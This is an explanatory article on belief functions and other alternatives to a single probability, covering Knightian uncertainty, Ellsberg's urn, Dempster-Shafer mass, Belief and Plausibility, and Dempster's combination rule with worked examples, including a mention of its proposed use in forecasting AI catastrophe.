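# Belief functions and other alternatives to a single probability, and their use in forecasting AI and other hard-to-test technologies

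## What kinds of uncertainty does a single probability leave out?

Probability theory, and most of the philosophy that uses it, represents a person's uncertainty about a statement with one number, which philosophers call a credence. It runs from 0 (certain that the statement is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). This method works well for dice, car insurance and tomorrow's weather. Its critics doubt that it works when there is little evidence, and they have developed alternatives. Belief functions leave some support uncommitted between the possible answers, and other models replace the single number with a range or a set of probabilities. People have proposed applying these alternatives to questions such as whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe.

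In 1854 the logician George Boole denied that the strength of an expectation, as a state of mind, had to fit any numerical scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a modern example of this doubt. Someone asked how confident they are that the world's mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 might say 0.75, but may have no reason to choose that over 0.75001 or 0.7497.

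### Credence, updating and expected utility

On the standard view, often called Bayesian, a person's credences obey the rules of probability. For instance, the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1. When new evidence arrives, the credences change by a fixed rule.

Suppose Ana is about to buy a used car and has a credence of 0.1 that its gearbox is failing. A mechanic has a test that flags 90% of failing gearboxes but also 10% of sound ones. Before the test, Ana's credence that the gearbox is failing and the test will flag it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Her credence that the gearbox is sound and the test will flag it anyway is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 as well. If the test does flag the gearbox, only these two possibilities remain, and they are equally probable. Her credence that the gearbox is failing rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. In general, the new credence in X after learning E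 (and nothing else) is

p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E).

This is Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation.

Credences also guide choices. Say a failing gearbox costs $2,000 to repair and a warranty against it costs $400. Without the warranty, Ana's expected loss before the test is 0.1 × $2,000 = $200, so the warranty is a bad buy. After the flag it is 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000, and the warranty is a good one. The rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the highest total. Economists call the total expected utility, "utility" being the value of an outcome to the person who chooses. (The example assumes that every dollar matters as much to Ana as the last.)

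Ana can defend her numbers. Repair records could supply the 0.1, and the mechanic has presumably tried the test on many gearboxes.

### Knight's distinction, and the reply from betting

Some probabilities are not backed by known frequencies or calculable odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot, now called Knightian uncertainty. The economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), summarised when Knight thought it prevailed: when the decision-maker does not know the relevant statistical frequencies, when nobody can calculate the odds in advance (as one can for a die), when the event is in some sense unique, or when an important decision comes only once.

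Many economists suspected that Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty made no difference to what people do. A person without statistics still has to act, and those actions may reveal how likely the person thinks an event is. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by the bets it would lead to. If you would rather win $10 if England bats first in a cricket match than if Australia does, you think England is more likely to bat first. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem, which shows that someone whose preferences among bets satisfy a short list of axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with a definite probability for every event. For such a person, Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty becomes risk. Knight had already conceded much of this. He thought that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would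 have to bet as if the chances of drawing each colour were equal.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg saw that one could check whether people's choices reflect probabilities. Savage's axioms are attractive, but if reasonable people still violate them after reflection in some class of cases, we can't infer probabilities from their choices in those cases.

The best-known case is an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. (Ellsberg's version had black balls instead of blue marbles.) You draw one marble at random, and each of four bets pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

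| Bet | Wins on | Winning marbles out of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | red | 30 |
| II | blue | unknown, 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | unknown, 30 to 90 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 60 |

People very commonly prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. In both cases, they choose the bet with a known number of winning marbles.

Now let r, b and y be your probabilities for red, blue and yellow. The prize is the same throughout, so someone who maximises expected utility simply picks the bet more likely to win. The two preferences then require

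- I over II: r > b
- IV over III: b + y > r + y

Subtracting y from both sides of the second line gives b > r, which contradicts the first. No probability function fits both choices, regardless of the size of the prize or how cautious the person is about money. The opposite pattern (II over I, and III over IV), which Ellsberg found less often, fits no probability function either, for the same reason. Preferring I and III is consistent, and only means that you think red is more likely than blue.

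These choices violate the axiom Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount on some event, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing under both I and II, and $100 under both III and IV. Apart from yellow, III is the same bet as I, and IV is the same as II. But paying out on yellow also changes the number of winning marbles in the bet on blue from unknown to exactly 60, and people seem to care about that.

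Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical choices to colleagues, many of them leading decision theorists, and gave them time to reconsider once they saw the conflict with the axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the axioms, while Jacob Marschak cheerfully broke them. When Ellsberg last tested him, Savage wanted to keep his choices even though they violated his own theory. Experimenters have since found the pattern in many subjects, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites experiments in which it was less common than people often assume. Economists call unknown or only partly known probabilities "ambiguity" and a preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion". Some decision rules permit Ellsberg's pattern, but the fact that people choose this way does not alone show that the choices are rational.

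Choosing bets I and IV may not even show a dislike of unknown odds in themselves. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet can often influence the odds. Suppose a bookmaker fills the urn after hearing which bet you have taken, putting in no blue marbles against bet II and no yellow ones against bet III. Bet II then never wins and bet III wins on 30 marbles, while I and IV still win on 30 and 60. I and IV now have the better chance of winning, and choosing both is no longer contradictory because b, the number of blue marbles, differs between the two choices. In a laboratory, where nobody refills the urn, the same habit would be a mistake.

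Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti tested for suspicion in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* (2023) by letting subjects choose their own winning colour, so that an experimenter could not know which colour to leave out. The subjects were 84 actuaries at a professional congress and 125 university students. They bet on a card from a deck that was half red and half black, and on one from a deck of 100 red and black cards in unknown proportion. Both groups still favoured the known deck, by an average of about 19% of the value of the bet they preferred.

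This is evidence against the explanation that people literally suspect the experimenter. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that they misapply a habit, since people can keep a habit after the reason for it is gone, and actuaries spend their careers pricing insurance for customers who may know more than they do. The study is stronger evidence against a different explanation, that ambiguity aversion comes from trouble calculating two-stage odds. Among students, aversion to a two-stage lottery with known odds was correlated with aversion to the unknown deck (a correlation of 0.48). Among the actuaries, the correlation was only 0.11 and not statistically significant.

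### Balance and weight of evidence

Ellsberg thought the choices depend on the quality of the information behind the likelihoods, as well as on how good the outcomes are and how likely they seem. Someone who has used all the available evidence to reach an estimate can still ask how far to trust it. The answer depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and whether it agrees, so a large but contradictory body of evidence can leave a question highly ambiguous. In a passage that Ellsberg quotes, Savage had already granted that we feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and complained that neither his theory nor any other he knew of made this notion less vague.

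In a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) called *The Weight of Arguments*, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it. The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, so new evidence may raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. But Keynes held that new evidence always adds to the weight, because it gives the conclusion a more substantial basis. He was not sure how important the idea was, and he thought the weights of two arguments could be compared only in a restricted class of cases.

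Thousands of tosses have shown that a coin is fair, so you give it a 50% chance of landing heads next time. You also give a 50% chance that a newly made chemical is toxic to fish, because nobody has tested it, you know nothing about its chemistry, and you see no reason to lean either way. The first probability rests on a great deal of evidence that happens to balance, and the second on almost none. Ten heads in a row should therefore barely change the first, but if the chemical killed a tank of fish, the second should rise most of the way to 1. It would also make sense to pay for a test of the chemical before betting on whether it is toxic, but not to pay for more tosses of the coin.

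A probability of 50% can reflect ample evidence, no evidence, or evidence that one outcome is much more likely without showing which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* retells an example about three tennis matches, which the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin published in 1982. In the first match, you know that the players are about equally good. In the second, you have never heard of either player. In the third, you have heard that one player is far better, but not which. You might give the player serving first a 50% chance of winning each match, but in the third you are fairly sure that the true chance is far from 50%.

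A single credence leaves this difference out, but a Bayesian can record part of it in how that credence would change with new evidence. Suppose you have a bent coin that nobody has tossed, and you begin with equal credence in every possible bias. Your credence in heads starts at 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one head, and reaches 11/12 after ten heads in a row. Someone certain that a coin is fair also starts at 1/2, but stays there. The rival models of uncertainty disagree about whether anyone has good grounds for starting with equal credence in every bias.

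### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Engineers and statisticians also sort uncertainty by its source. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Ellsberg's urn involves both. Uncertainty about which marble you will draw is aleatory, and uncertainty about how many marbles are blue is epistemic, since you could resolve it by counting them. If you give red and blue a credence of 1/3 each, counting the marbles could change only your credence in blue.

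The distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is different from Knight's. If you toss a fair coin and cover it with your hand, the outcome is fixed and your uncertainty is entirely epistemic, yet you know the odds as well as you did before the toss. Knightian uncertainty also requires that nothing you know gives you a well-grounded probability. The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what you can measure. A physicist with an exact record of how the coin left the thumb might treat uncertainty about the toss itself as epistemic.

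### Hard-to-test questions about technology

A question about technology is hard to test when there are few comparable past cases, there is no agreed theory for working out an answer, and the answer will come late or never.

Without comparable cases, forecasters have no frequency to start from, and without a theory, they can't calculate the odds as one does for a die. Without feedback, they can't correct their errors. A weather forecaster who says 70% too often finds out within weeks, but someone who forecasts the state of the world in 2100 does not find out. If a government bans a technology, nobody learns what it would have done.

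Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) describe a wider category called severe uncertainty in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on science, medicine and technology. Severe uncertainty covers cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities to put into it, the right theory of rational choice, or the ethical questions that the uncertainty raises. They complain that technology developers often ignore such uncertainty because exact methods handle it badly. They also quote a later remark by Keynes about the prospect of a European war, and the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years: "We simply do not know." The copper question is much easier to test than some current questions about AI, however, because copper has a long price record and the answer will be known in twenty years.

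The temperature in 2080 is an intermediate case, because the answer is decades away and there is only one Earth to observe, but climate scientists share a body of physics. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe has all three features to a high degree. People disagree about which past events resemble it, if any do. No accepted theory predicts how systems more capable than their makers would behave, and if the worst forecasts came true, there might be nobody left to check them. Narrower questions about the same technology can be quite easy to test. For example, there is a record of forecasts similar to whether an AI system will pass a particular examination by next December, and the answer will be known on a fixed date.

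## How do belief functions separate evidence from ignorance?

Someone might assign a credence of 50% both to a fair coin landing heads and to a new chemical harming fish, even if nobody has tested the chemical on fish. A belief function lets someone who knows nothing about the chemical leave some or all of their belief uncommitted. Their degrees of belief in a statement and its negation can then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall represents their ignorance.

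Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, worked out the mathematics in the 1960s to draw conclusions from samples. He called his quantities upper and lower probabilities. Glenn Shafer, who learned of them in Dempster's course, developed them into a general theory of evidence in his book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalled that he wanted to leave the word "probability" to objective chances, such as those of dice, and build a new theory around the word "belief". Most people now call the result Dempster-Shafer theory.

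### Betty and the fallen limb

Shafer (2016), in *Probability judgement*, imagined a friend telling him that a tree limb has fallen on his car. He gives a probability of 0.9 that she is reliable and 0.1 that she is unreliable. If she is reliable, a limb fell. If she is unreliable, her statement could still be true, since careless people are often right. Her testimony therefore gives him a 0.9 degree of belief that a limb fell and a degree of belief of 0, not 0.1, that no limb fell, because the 0.1 probability that she is unreliable supports neither possibility.

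If the 0.9 were an ordinary probability that a limb fell, Shafer would have to assign the remaining 0.1 to the car being untouched, though nothing Betty said supports that. The zero means only that Betty has given him no reason to think the car is fine, not that he is certain about the limb.

The English clergyman George Hooper published rules of this kind for weighing testimony in 1699, before Thomas Bayes was born. One of them covers hearsay. If Betty is only repeating what Sally told her, and each of them is reliable with probability 0.9, Hooper's rule gives a degree of belief of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 that a limb fell, and the remaining 0.19 still isn't evidence that no limb fell.

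### Mass, Belief and Plausibility

The formal theory starts with a frame of discernment, which is a list of possible answers to a question. You assume that exactly one is true. For Betty's story, the frame has two answers, "fell" and "did not fall".

A frame also has to be detailed enough to express what the evidence bears on. In Shafer's example, Sherlock Holmes finds signs of an inside job, but he can't use them if his list of possibilities doesn't distinguish insiders from outsiders.

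A mass function m then divides one unit of support among sets of answers. No mass is negative, the masses add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. Mass on a set with several members is support for the set as a whole, which you have no grounds to divide among the members. Betty's testimony gives

- m({fell}) = 0.9
- m({fell, did not fall}) = 0.1

The Belief in a statement A is the total mass on sets that guarantee it. Its Plausibility is the total mass on sets that do not rule it out:

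Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that share at least one answer with A = 1 − Bel(not A)

In Betty's case, "fell" has a Belief of 0.9 and a Plausibility of 1, and "did not fall" has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.1.

Ordinary probability is the special case in which all the mass sits on single answers, which makes Belief and Plausibility equal. At the other extreme, someone with no evidence puts a mass of 1 on the whole frame, so each answer has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1. "Toxic" gets 0 and 1 for the untested chemical, while "heads" gets 0.5 and 0.5 for the fair coin. Giving both numbers partly records what Keynes called the weight of evidence. Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, had people use belief functions for this purpose in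 hypothetical legal cases.

Putting all the mass on the whole frame also gives toxicity a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1 however the possible answers are listed. Equal probabilities do depend on the list. Someone who spreads credence equally over "toxic" and "harmless" gives toxicity 1/2. If they split "toxic" into "toxic to all fish" and "toxic to only some fish" and spread credence equally again, toxicity gets 2/3, although they have learned nothing.

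Three numbers fully describe the mass function for a yes-or-no question. *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians* (Dempster, 2007) gives every statement a probability for it, a probability against it and a probability of "don't know". If the question is whether a catastrophe will happen, these form the confidence triplet [C, N, I], where C stands for catastrophe, N for no catastrophe and I for ignorance. Belief in catastrophe is C, and the plausibility of catastrophe is C + I.

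### A die with three unseen sides

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes using Belief and Plausibility for questions about AI catastrophe and introduces them with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, but you don't know what is on the other three. How likely is it that the next roll will show a star?

The die fits the construction in Dempster's *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967). You start with something you have probabilities for, here the side that lands face up. You then match each possible outcome with the set of answers it leaves open. Dempster calls this matching a "multivalued mapping". Assuming the die is fair, each side has a mass of 1/6.

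| Sides | How many | Answers left open | Mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starred | 1 | star | 1/6 |
| Blank | 2 | no star | 2/6 |
| Unseen | 3 | star, no star | 3/6 |

Dempster's lower probability of a star is the total probability of the outcomes that leave "star" as the only possibility, and his upper probability is the total for all outcomes that leave it possible. Shafer calls these Belief and Plausibility. Belief in a star is 1/6, and its Plausibility is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. For "no star", Belief is 2/6 and Plausibility is 5/6.

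The roll is random, and you also don't know what is on three of the sides. If you looked at them, the 3/6 would move onto "star" and "no star", and Belief and Plausibility would both equal the true chance. That chance has to be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, so in this example Belief and Plausibility before you look are its lowest and highest possible values. Belief functions in general don't have to be read as limits on an unknown probability, and Dempster and Shafer both objected to reading them that way.

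### Getting back to a single number

Suppose someone offers you a bet on the star and you want one probability. Dempster showed that however you divide each set's mass among its members, the result is a probability function that lies between the lower and upper probabilities. So the masses alone allow any probability from 1/6 to 4/6 for the star, and you need a further assumption to pick one.

Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher who developed his own version of the theory, divided each mass equally. He called the result the pignistic probability, from the Latin *pignus*, a wager. Each answer gets its share of every set that contains it:

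pignistic probability of x = sum of m(A) / (number of answers in A), over all sets A containing x

The star's pignistic probability is 1/6 + (1/2 × 3/6) = 5/12, or about 0.42. This is the right number to use if each unseen side is as likely to have a star as not. But it again depends on how you list the answers. If your frame is "star", "blank", "circle" and "square", and an unseen side could be any of them, the star gets only a quarter of the uncommitted mass, and its probability drops to 1/6 + (1/4 × 3/6) = 7/24, or about 0.29.

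Lohn ignored the uncommitted mass and used the normalised-belief probability, C/(C+N), which here is (1/6) / (1/6 + 2/6) = 1/3. Using it means assuming that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, of which one in three has a star. That is reasonable if you saw three sides at random, but not if the owner of the die chose which ones to show you. A Bayesian who saw three random sides, and who began with equal credence in every number of stars from zero to six, would get 11/30, or about 0.37.

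The normalised-belief probability goes badly wrong when the evidence is more lopsided. Betty's triplet is [0.9, 0, 0.1], so the formula gives 0.9/0.9 = 1, which is certainty, even though she is only 90% reliable. It would give the same result for a witness who is 1% reliable. The pignistic probability for Betty's limb is a more sensible 0.95. When there is no evidence at all, the normalised-belief formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, while the pignistic probability is 0.5, so the untested chemical again gets the same probability as a fair coin.

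Strat argued in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* (1990) that when there isn't enough information, no theory can prescribe an action without an added assumption. The case for starting from masses anyway is that you can see where the assumption comes in and how much it changes the answer.

### Evidence for two answers out of three

On a yes-or-no question, uncommitted mass can only go to "yes or no", which rules out neither answer. With three or more possible answers, evidence can support a smaller set of them without favoring one answer in that set. Dempster gave the example of an unreliable counter that reads 5. You might put a mass of 0.5 on 5, 0.25 on "4 or 5" and 0.25 on "5 or 6". Belief that the true count is 5 is then 0.5, and Belief that it is 4 or 5 is 0.75.

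Suppose we ask when a fusion power plant will first sell electricity commercially. The possible answers are "early" (before 2040), "middle" (2040 to 2060) and "late" (after 2060 or never). An engineering study concludes that the answer is "middle".

Suppose, purely for illustration, that you have looked at many studies of this kind about other technologies. In 20% of them, sound analysis supported both dates. In 50%, the earliest date was sound but the latest was guesswork, because the engineers had a good idea of how long the necessary steps would take at a minimum, and none of how long delays would last. The remaining 30% were worthless. If you have no way to tell which kind of study this is, your masses are

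- m({middle}) = 0.2
- m({middle, late}) = 0.5
- m({early, middle, late}) = 0.3

| Statement | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 1 |
| Late | 0 | 0.8 |
| Middle or late | 0.7 | 1 |

You have a Belief of 0.7 that commercial fusion will not come before 2040, but only 0.2 and 0 in the two answers that make up that statement. No probability function can assign these values, because the probabilities of "middle" and "late" would have to add up to 0.7. A forecaster who had to give three probabilities would need to split the remaining 0.5 between "middle" and "late", with no basis in the study for how to split it.

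An equal split gives pignistic probabilities of 0.1 for early, 0.55 for middle and 0.35 for late. Keeping only the mass on single answers and rescaling it ignores the largest piece of evidence in the example and gives "middle" a probability of 1.

### Shafer's constructive reading

On Shafer's view, a Belief of 0.7 is a judgement that someone constructs by comparing their evidence with a standard example. Bayesians compare theirs with games of chance. If my credence in rain is 0.7, my evidence for rain is about as strong as my evidence that I'll draw a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red. For belief functions, the simplest standard is a witness who is reliable with a known probability. Degrees of belief about one question (did a limb fall?) then come from probabilities for another (is Betty reliable?).

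Shafer used the example of a coded message to explain evidence with more than two possible meanings. Someone picks a code at random from a list, with known probabilities, and uses it to send you a true message. You know the list but not which code was picked, so you decode the message with every code on the list. If code 1 has probability 0.2 and decodes the message as "middle", you put a mass of 0.2 on {middle}. The fusion study works the same way, with its three possible levels of quality in place of the codes.

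In *Constructive Probability* (1981), Shafer proposed breaking evidence into intuitively independent parts, judging each part separately and combining the judgements by formal rules. The main rule is Dempster's, which multiplies the masses from different sources.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer explains that the 0.9 is the frequency with which he had found witnesses like Betty reliable. None of them had ever told him that a tree had fallen on his car, and he needed no statistics about trees. This makes belief functions attractive for questions without comparable past cases, since the source or method may have a track record even when the event has none.

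The borrowing is valid only if what Betty said doesn't change the probability that she is reliable. Suppose a limb falls on the car on one day in 1,000, and a reliable Betty reports it whenever it happens and never otherwise. An unreliable Betty tells this story on one day in 100, whether or not it is true. The probability of hearing the story from a reliable Betty is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and from an unreliable Betty 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. After she tells it, the probability that she is reliable falls from 0.9 to 0.0009/0.0019, or about 0.47, and the probability that a limb fell is also about 0.47.

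Given those numbers, a Belief of 0.9 would be a poor guide to what happened. In belief-function terms, the rarity of falling limbs is further evidence, and leaving it out is a mistake. Shafer's defence was that people sometimes cannot construct a convincing probability for the question itself. Few people could say, for example, how often unreliable friends make up stories about falling limbs. He also held that Bayesian updating requires the same kind of intuitive judgement about independence.

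Shafer tried both methods on his own house in Kansas, which was built in stages. He wanted to know whether the section with the concrete floor or the one with the oak floor came first. He had five clues, and his frame had seven possibilities because most of the clues concerned the wall between the two sections and its foundation. For example, the concrete under the wall seemed to be part of the concrete floor, a clue he scored at 0.98. A neighbour thought the original building had been a quarry office, which pointed directly to the concrete section, but Shafer scored this clue at only 0.08.

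Dempster's rule gave a Belief of 0.98 that the concrete section came first. The other 0.02 stayed uncommitted, so Belief that the oak section came first was 0. Shafer also reported 0.98 for the concrete section from a Bayesian analysis, but the numbers he listed give more than 0.999, and about 0.0002 for the oak section. The Bayesian analysis needed prior probabilities for all seven possibilities, as well as judgements of how much more likely each clue was under some of them than under others. Both methods favoured the concrete section, but this agreement is a weak test of either because the same person chose both sets of numbers from the same clues.

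In the late 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky asked Shafer whether his rules were meant to describe how people reason or to prescribe how they should. Shafer answered "Neither". He saw his theory and the Bayesian one as ways of assessing evidence, either of which might or might not give persuasive results in a particular problem.

### Reception and unfinished business

Shafer wrote the book to explain a conjecture about how the weight of evidence changes when one describes a problem in finer detail. Few readers noticed the conjecture, even after another mathematician proved its main point. The book succeeded instead because readers liked the opening chapters, which challenged Bayesian orthodoxy, gave simple examples and represented ignorance as zero belief on both sides of a question. Engineers could also follow the mathematics, and Shafer thought it helped that he had left so much for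 others to do.

According to Shafer, only one person besides himself and Dempster published a journal article on belief functions in the 1970s. Then, at an AI conference in Vancouver in August 1981, three papers recommended the theory for reasoning under uncertainty. In one of them, Jeffrey Barnett named it Dempster-Shafer. Researchers at the time were building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, and needed a way to handle partial evidence. Shafer and his colleagues at the University of Kansas also applied belief functions to financial auditing, where most of the evidence doesn't come from statistical samples.

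Statisticians were much less interested. Shafer described belief functions as largely dormant in mathematical statistics since the 1980s, while faster computation made Bayesian methods far more useful. He had moved on too, because by the end of the 1980s he felt he was repeating himself. A paper he wrote in 1982 on making decisions with belief functions was not published until 2016.

Dempster and Shafer, the theory's founders, complained in their foreword to *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions*, edited by Yager and Liu (2007), that people were still asking the questions of the 1980s, such as how to tell whether two bodies of evidence are independent and what to do if they are not. They also found continuing disagreement about what the numbers mean. Smets (2000) blamed much of the confusion on the name Dempster-Shafer, because it covers several different models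 that use the same mathematical object.

*Reasoning with random sets* (Cuzzolin, 2024) still listed two questions as unsettled: how to interpret belief functions and which rule to use for combining evidence. The choice of rule seems to depend on how reliable and independent the sources are, and Cuzzolin noted that this information is hard to obtain.

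## How is evidence from several sources combined, and when does the result mislead?

Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine belief functions, multiplies the masses from different sources, drops the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. This works well if the sources are independent and none of them rules out too much. Otherwise, the rule can make an answer certain even though every source gave it very little support. Researchers have proposed many replacements, which mostly differ in how they handle contradictions.

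### Two witnesses who disagree

Lohn uses an example with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett is 75% reliable and accuses Professor Plum. There was only one killer, who might be someone other than Mustard or Plum.

Peacock's testimony puts a mass of 0.8 on {Mustard} and leaves 0.2 on the whole frame, because you learn nothing from an unreliable witness. Scarlett's testimony puts 0.75 on {Plum} and leaves 0.25 on the whole frame. If the two witnesses' reliabilities have nothing to do with each other, you can multiply the numbers:

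| Peacock | Scarlett | Product | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reliable | unreliable | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| unreliable | reliable | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| unreliable | unreliable | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | nothing |
| reliable | reliable | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | contradiction |

The combination in the last row is impossible, so its product, 0.6, is the conflict K. Dempster's rule drops that product and divides the others by 1 − K = 0.4, which gives 0.5 for Mustard, 0.375 for Plum and 0.125 uncommitted. The claim that Mustard did it has a Belief of 0.5 and a Plausibility of 0.625.

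In general, for two mass functions m₁ and m₂ on the same frame,

K = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B, C with no answer in common

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose shared answers are exactly A] / (1 − K)

The division applies Bayesian updating to the witnesses instead of the suspects. You started with a probability of 0.8 that Peacock was reliable. Once you learn that at least one witness is not reliable, that probability falls to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

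You can combine more than two sources in any order and get the same answer. The rule cannot be used when K is 1, because it would divide by zero (*General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs*, 2009). K is 1 if you are certain that both witnesses are reliable and they contradict each other.

### Witnesses who agree

If Peacock and Scarlett both accuse Mustard, there is no conflict. The accusation lacks support only if both are unreliable, so Belief that Mustard did it is 1 − (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.95. Shafer traces this rule to George Hooper, who also gave the rule for hearsay. For two witnesses with reliabilities p₁ and p₂,

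Belief = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Belief rises quickly as witnesses accumulate. If ten witnesses accuse Mustard and each is only 30% reliable, the combined belief in his guilt is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. That figure is reasonable if each witness has a separate reason to accuse him, but far too high if all ten are repeating one rumour.

Whether one witness is reliable has to be independent of whether the other is. Their statements don't have to be independent, since two reliable witnesses to the same crime will agree because they saw the same thing.

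Suppose Peacock and Scarlett are both only repeating what the butler told them, and the butler is 90% reliable. By the hearsay rule, Peacock's story alone gives a Belief of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and Scarlett's gives 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. Combining these as if they were independent gives 0.909. But they aren't independent, because both stories fail whenever the butler is wrong. The right figure is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and it can't exceed 0.9 however many people repeat the butler's story.

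Shafer's remedy is to divide the evidence into smaller pieces until their uncertainties are independent. In this case, that means judging the butler's reliability once, then judging how faithfully each listener repeats him.

Shafer also requires that nothing systematically bias how the sources' statements interact. Suppose there are ten suspects, all equally likely to be guilty, and an unreliable witness names one of the ten at random. If one witness, Peacock, names Mustard and another, Scarlett, names Plum, Bayesian updating gives Mustard a probability of 0.5125 and Plum 0.3875. Dempster's rule gives the same numbers if you split the 0.125 it leaves uncommitted equally among the ten suspects. But if both witnesses name Mustard, Bayesian updating gives 0.993, while Dempster's rule with an equal split gives 0.955. The results differ because unreliable witnesses would seldom name the same person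 by chance, so agreement is evidence that the witnesses are reliable, and Dempster's rule leaves out this evidence.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected that Bayesian theory at least has formal methods for deciding whether data are independent, while Shafer offered only intuition. Shafer answered that you still have to decide, without help from those methods, whether to make the judgement they rely on. That is a fair answer for a single murder, since nobody has records of how often these two witnesses are wrong together. It is less convincing for sources that report often, because a statistician can count how often the errors of two laboratories coincide if each has run the same thousand tests.

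### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, gave the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions. Doctor A gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Doctor B gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01.

| | B: concussion (0.99) | B: tumour (0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A: meningitis (0.99)** | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
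| **A: tumour (0.01)** | contradiction, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

The conflict is 0.9999, and the remaining 0.0001 is on the tumour. Dempster's rule divides that 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives 1, so the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

The doctors' exact numbers make no difference. If each had given the tumour 0.1 or 0.4 instead of 0.01, the result would still be 1. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* calls this even harder to accept.

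This happens because each doctor also ruled something out. Doctor A put no mass on concussion, which gives it a Plausibility of 0, and Doctor B did the same for meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour is left. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, points out that Bayes' theorem gives an equally strange result unless you allow for one of the doctors being wrong.

The paradox disappears if each doctor moves 0.01 of their mass to the diagnosis they had given 0. Suppose Doctor A gives 0.98 to meningitis, 0.01 to the tumour and 0.01 to concussion, and Doctor B gives the same numbers with meningitis and concussion swapped. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion about 0.497 each and the tumour, which had been certain, about 0.005. The original result did follow from the doctors' numbers, but the rule is dangerous to use on people who write 0 when they mean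 "very unlikely".

Discounting removes the zeros more systematically. If you think a source is reliable with probability r, you multiply all its masses by r and put the remaining 1 − r on the whole frame. (Discounting a flat accusation in this way gives Peacock's 0.8.) If both doctors are 90% reliable, meningitis and concussion each get a Belief of 0.47, the tumour gets 0.01, and 0.05 stays uncommitted. Even if both are 99% reliable, the tumour gets only 0.015.

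*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that discounting can help, but argues that it does not fix the rule when the conflict remains high. It also objects to the advice to check the level of conflict before trusting a result, because any threshold would be arbitrary. A limit of 0.70, for example, would mean accepting a result with a conflict of 0.6999 and rejecting one with 0.7001.

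The point about thresholds is a good one, and Shafer also thought that what counts as too much conflict is relative, since conflict normally grows as you combine more evidence. But high conflict alone doesn't make the result absurd. If both doctors' reports are discounted to 90% reliability, the conflict is still 0.81, and the answer is sensible.

But discounting can make the result depend heavily on reliabilities that nobody knows precisely. Suppose Doctor A is 99% reliable and Doctor B is 90% reliable. Meningitis then gets a Belief of 0.90 and concussion only 0.08, because the doctors almost certainly can't both be right and B is ten times as likely as A to be unreliable. The diagnosis therefore depends on the difference between 99% and 90% reliability, which would be hard to detect with few past cases to go on.

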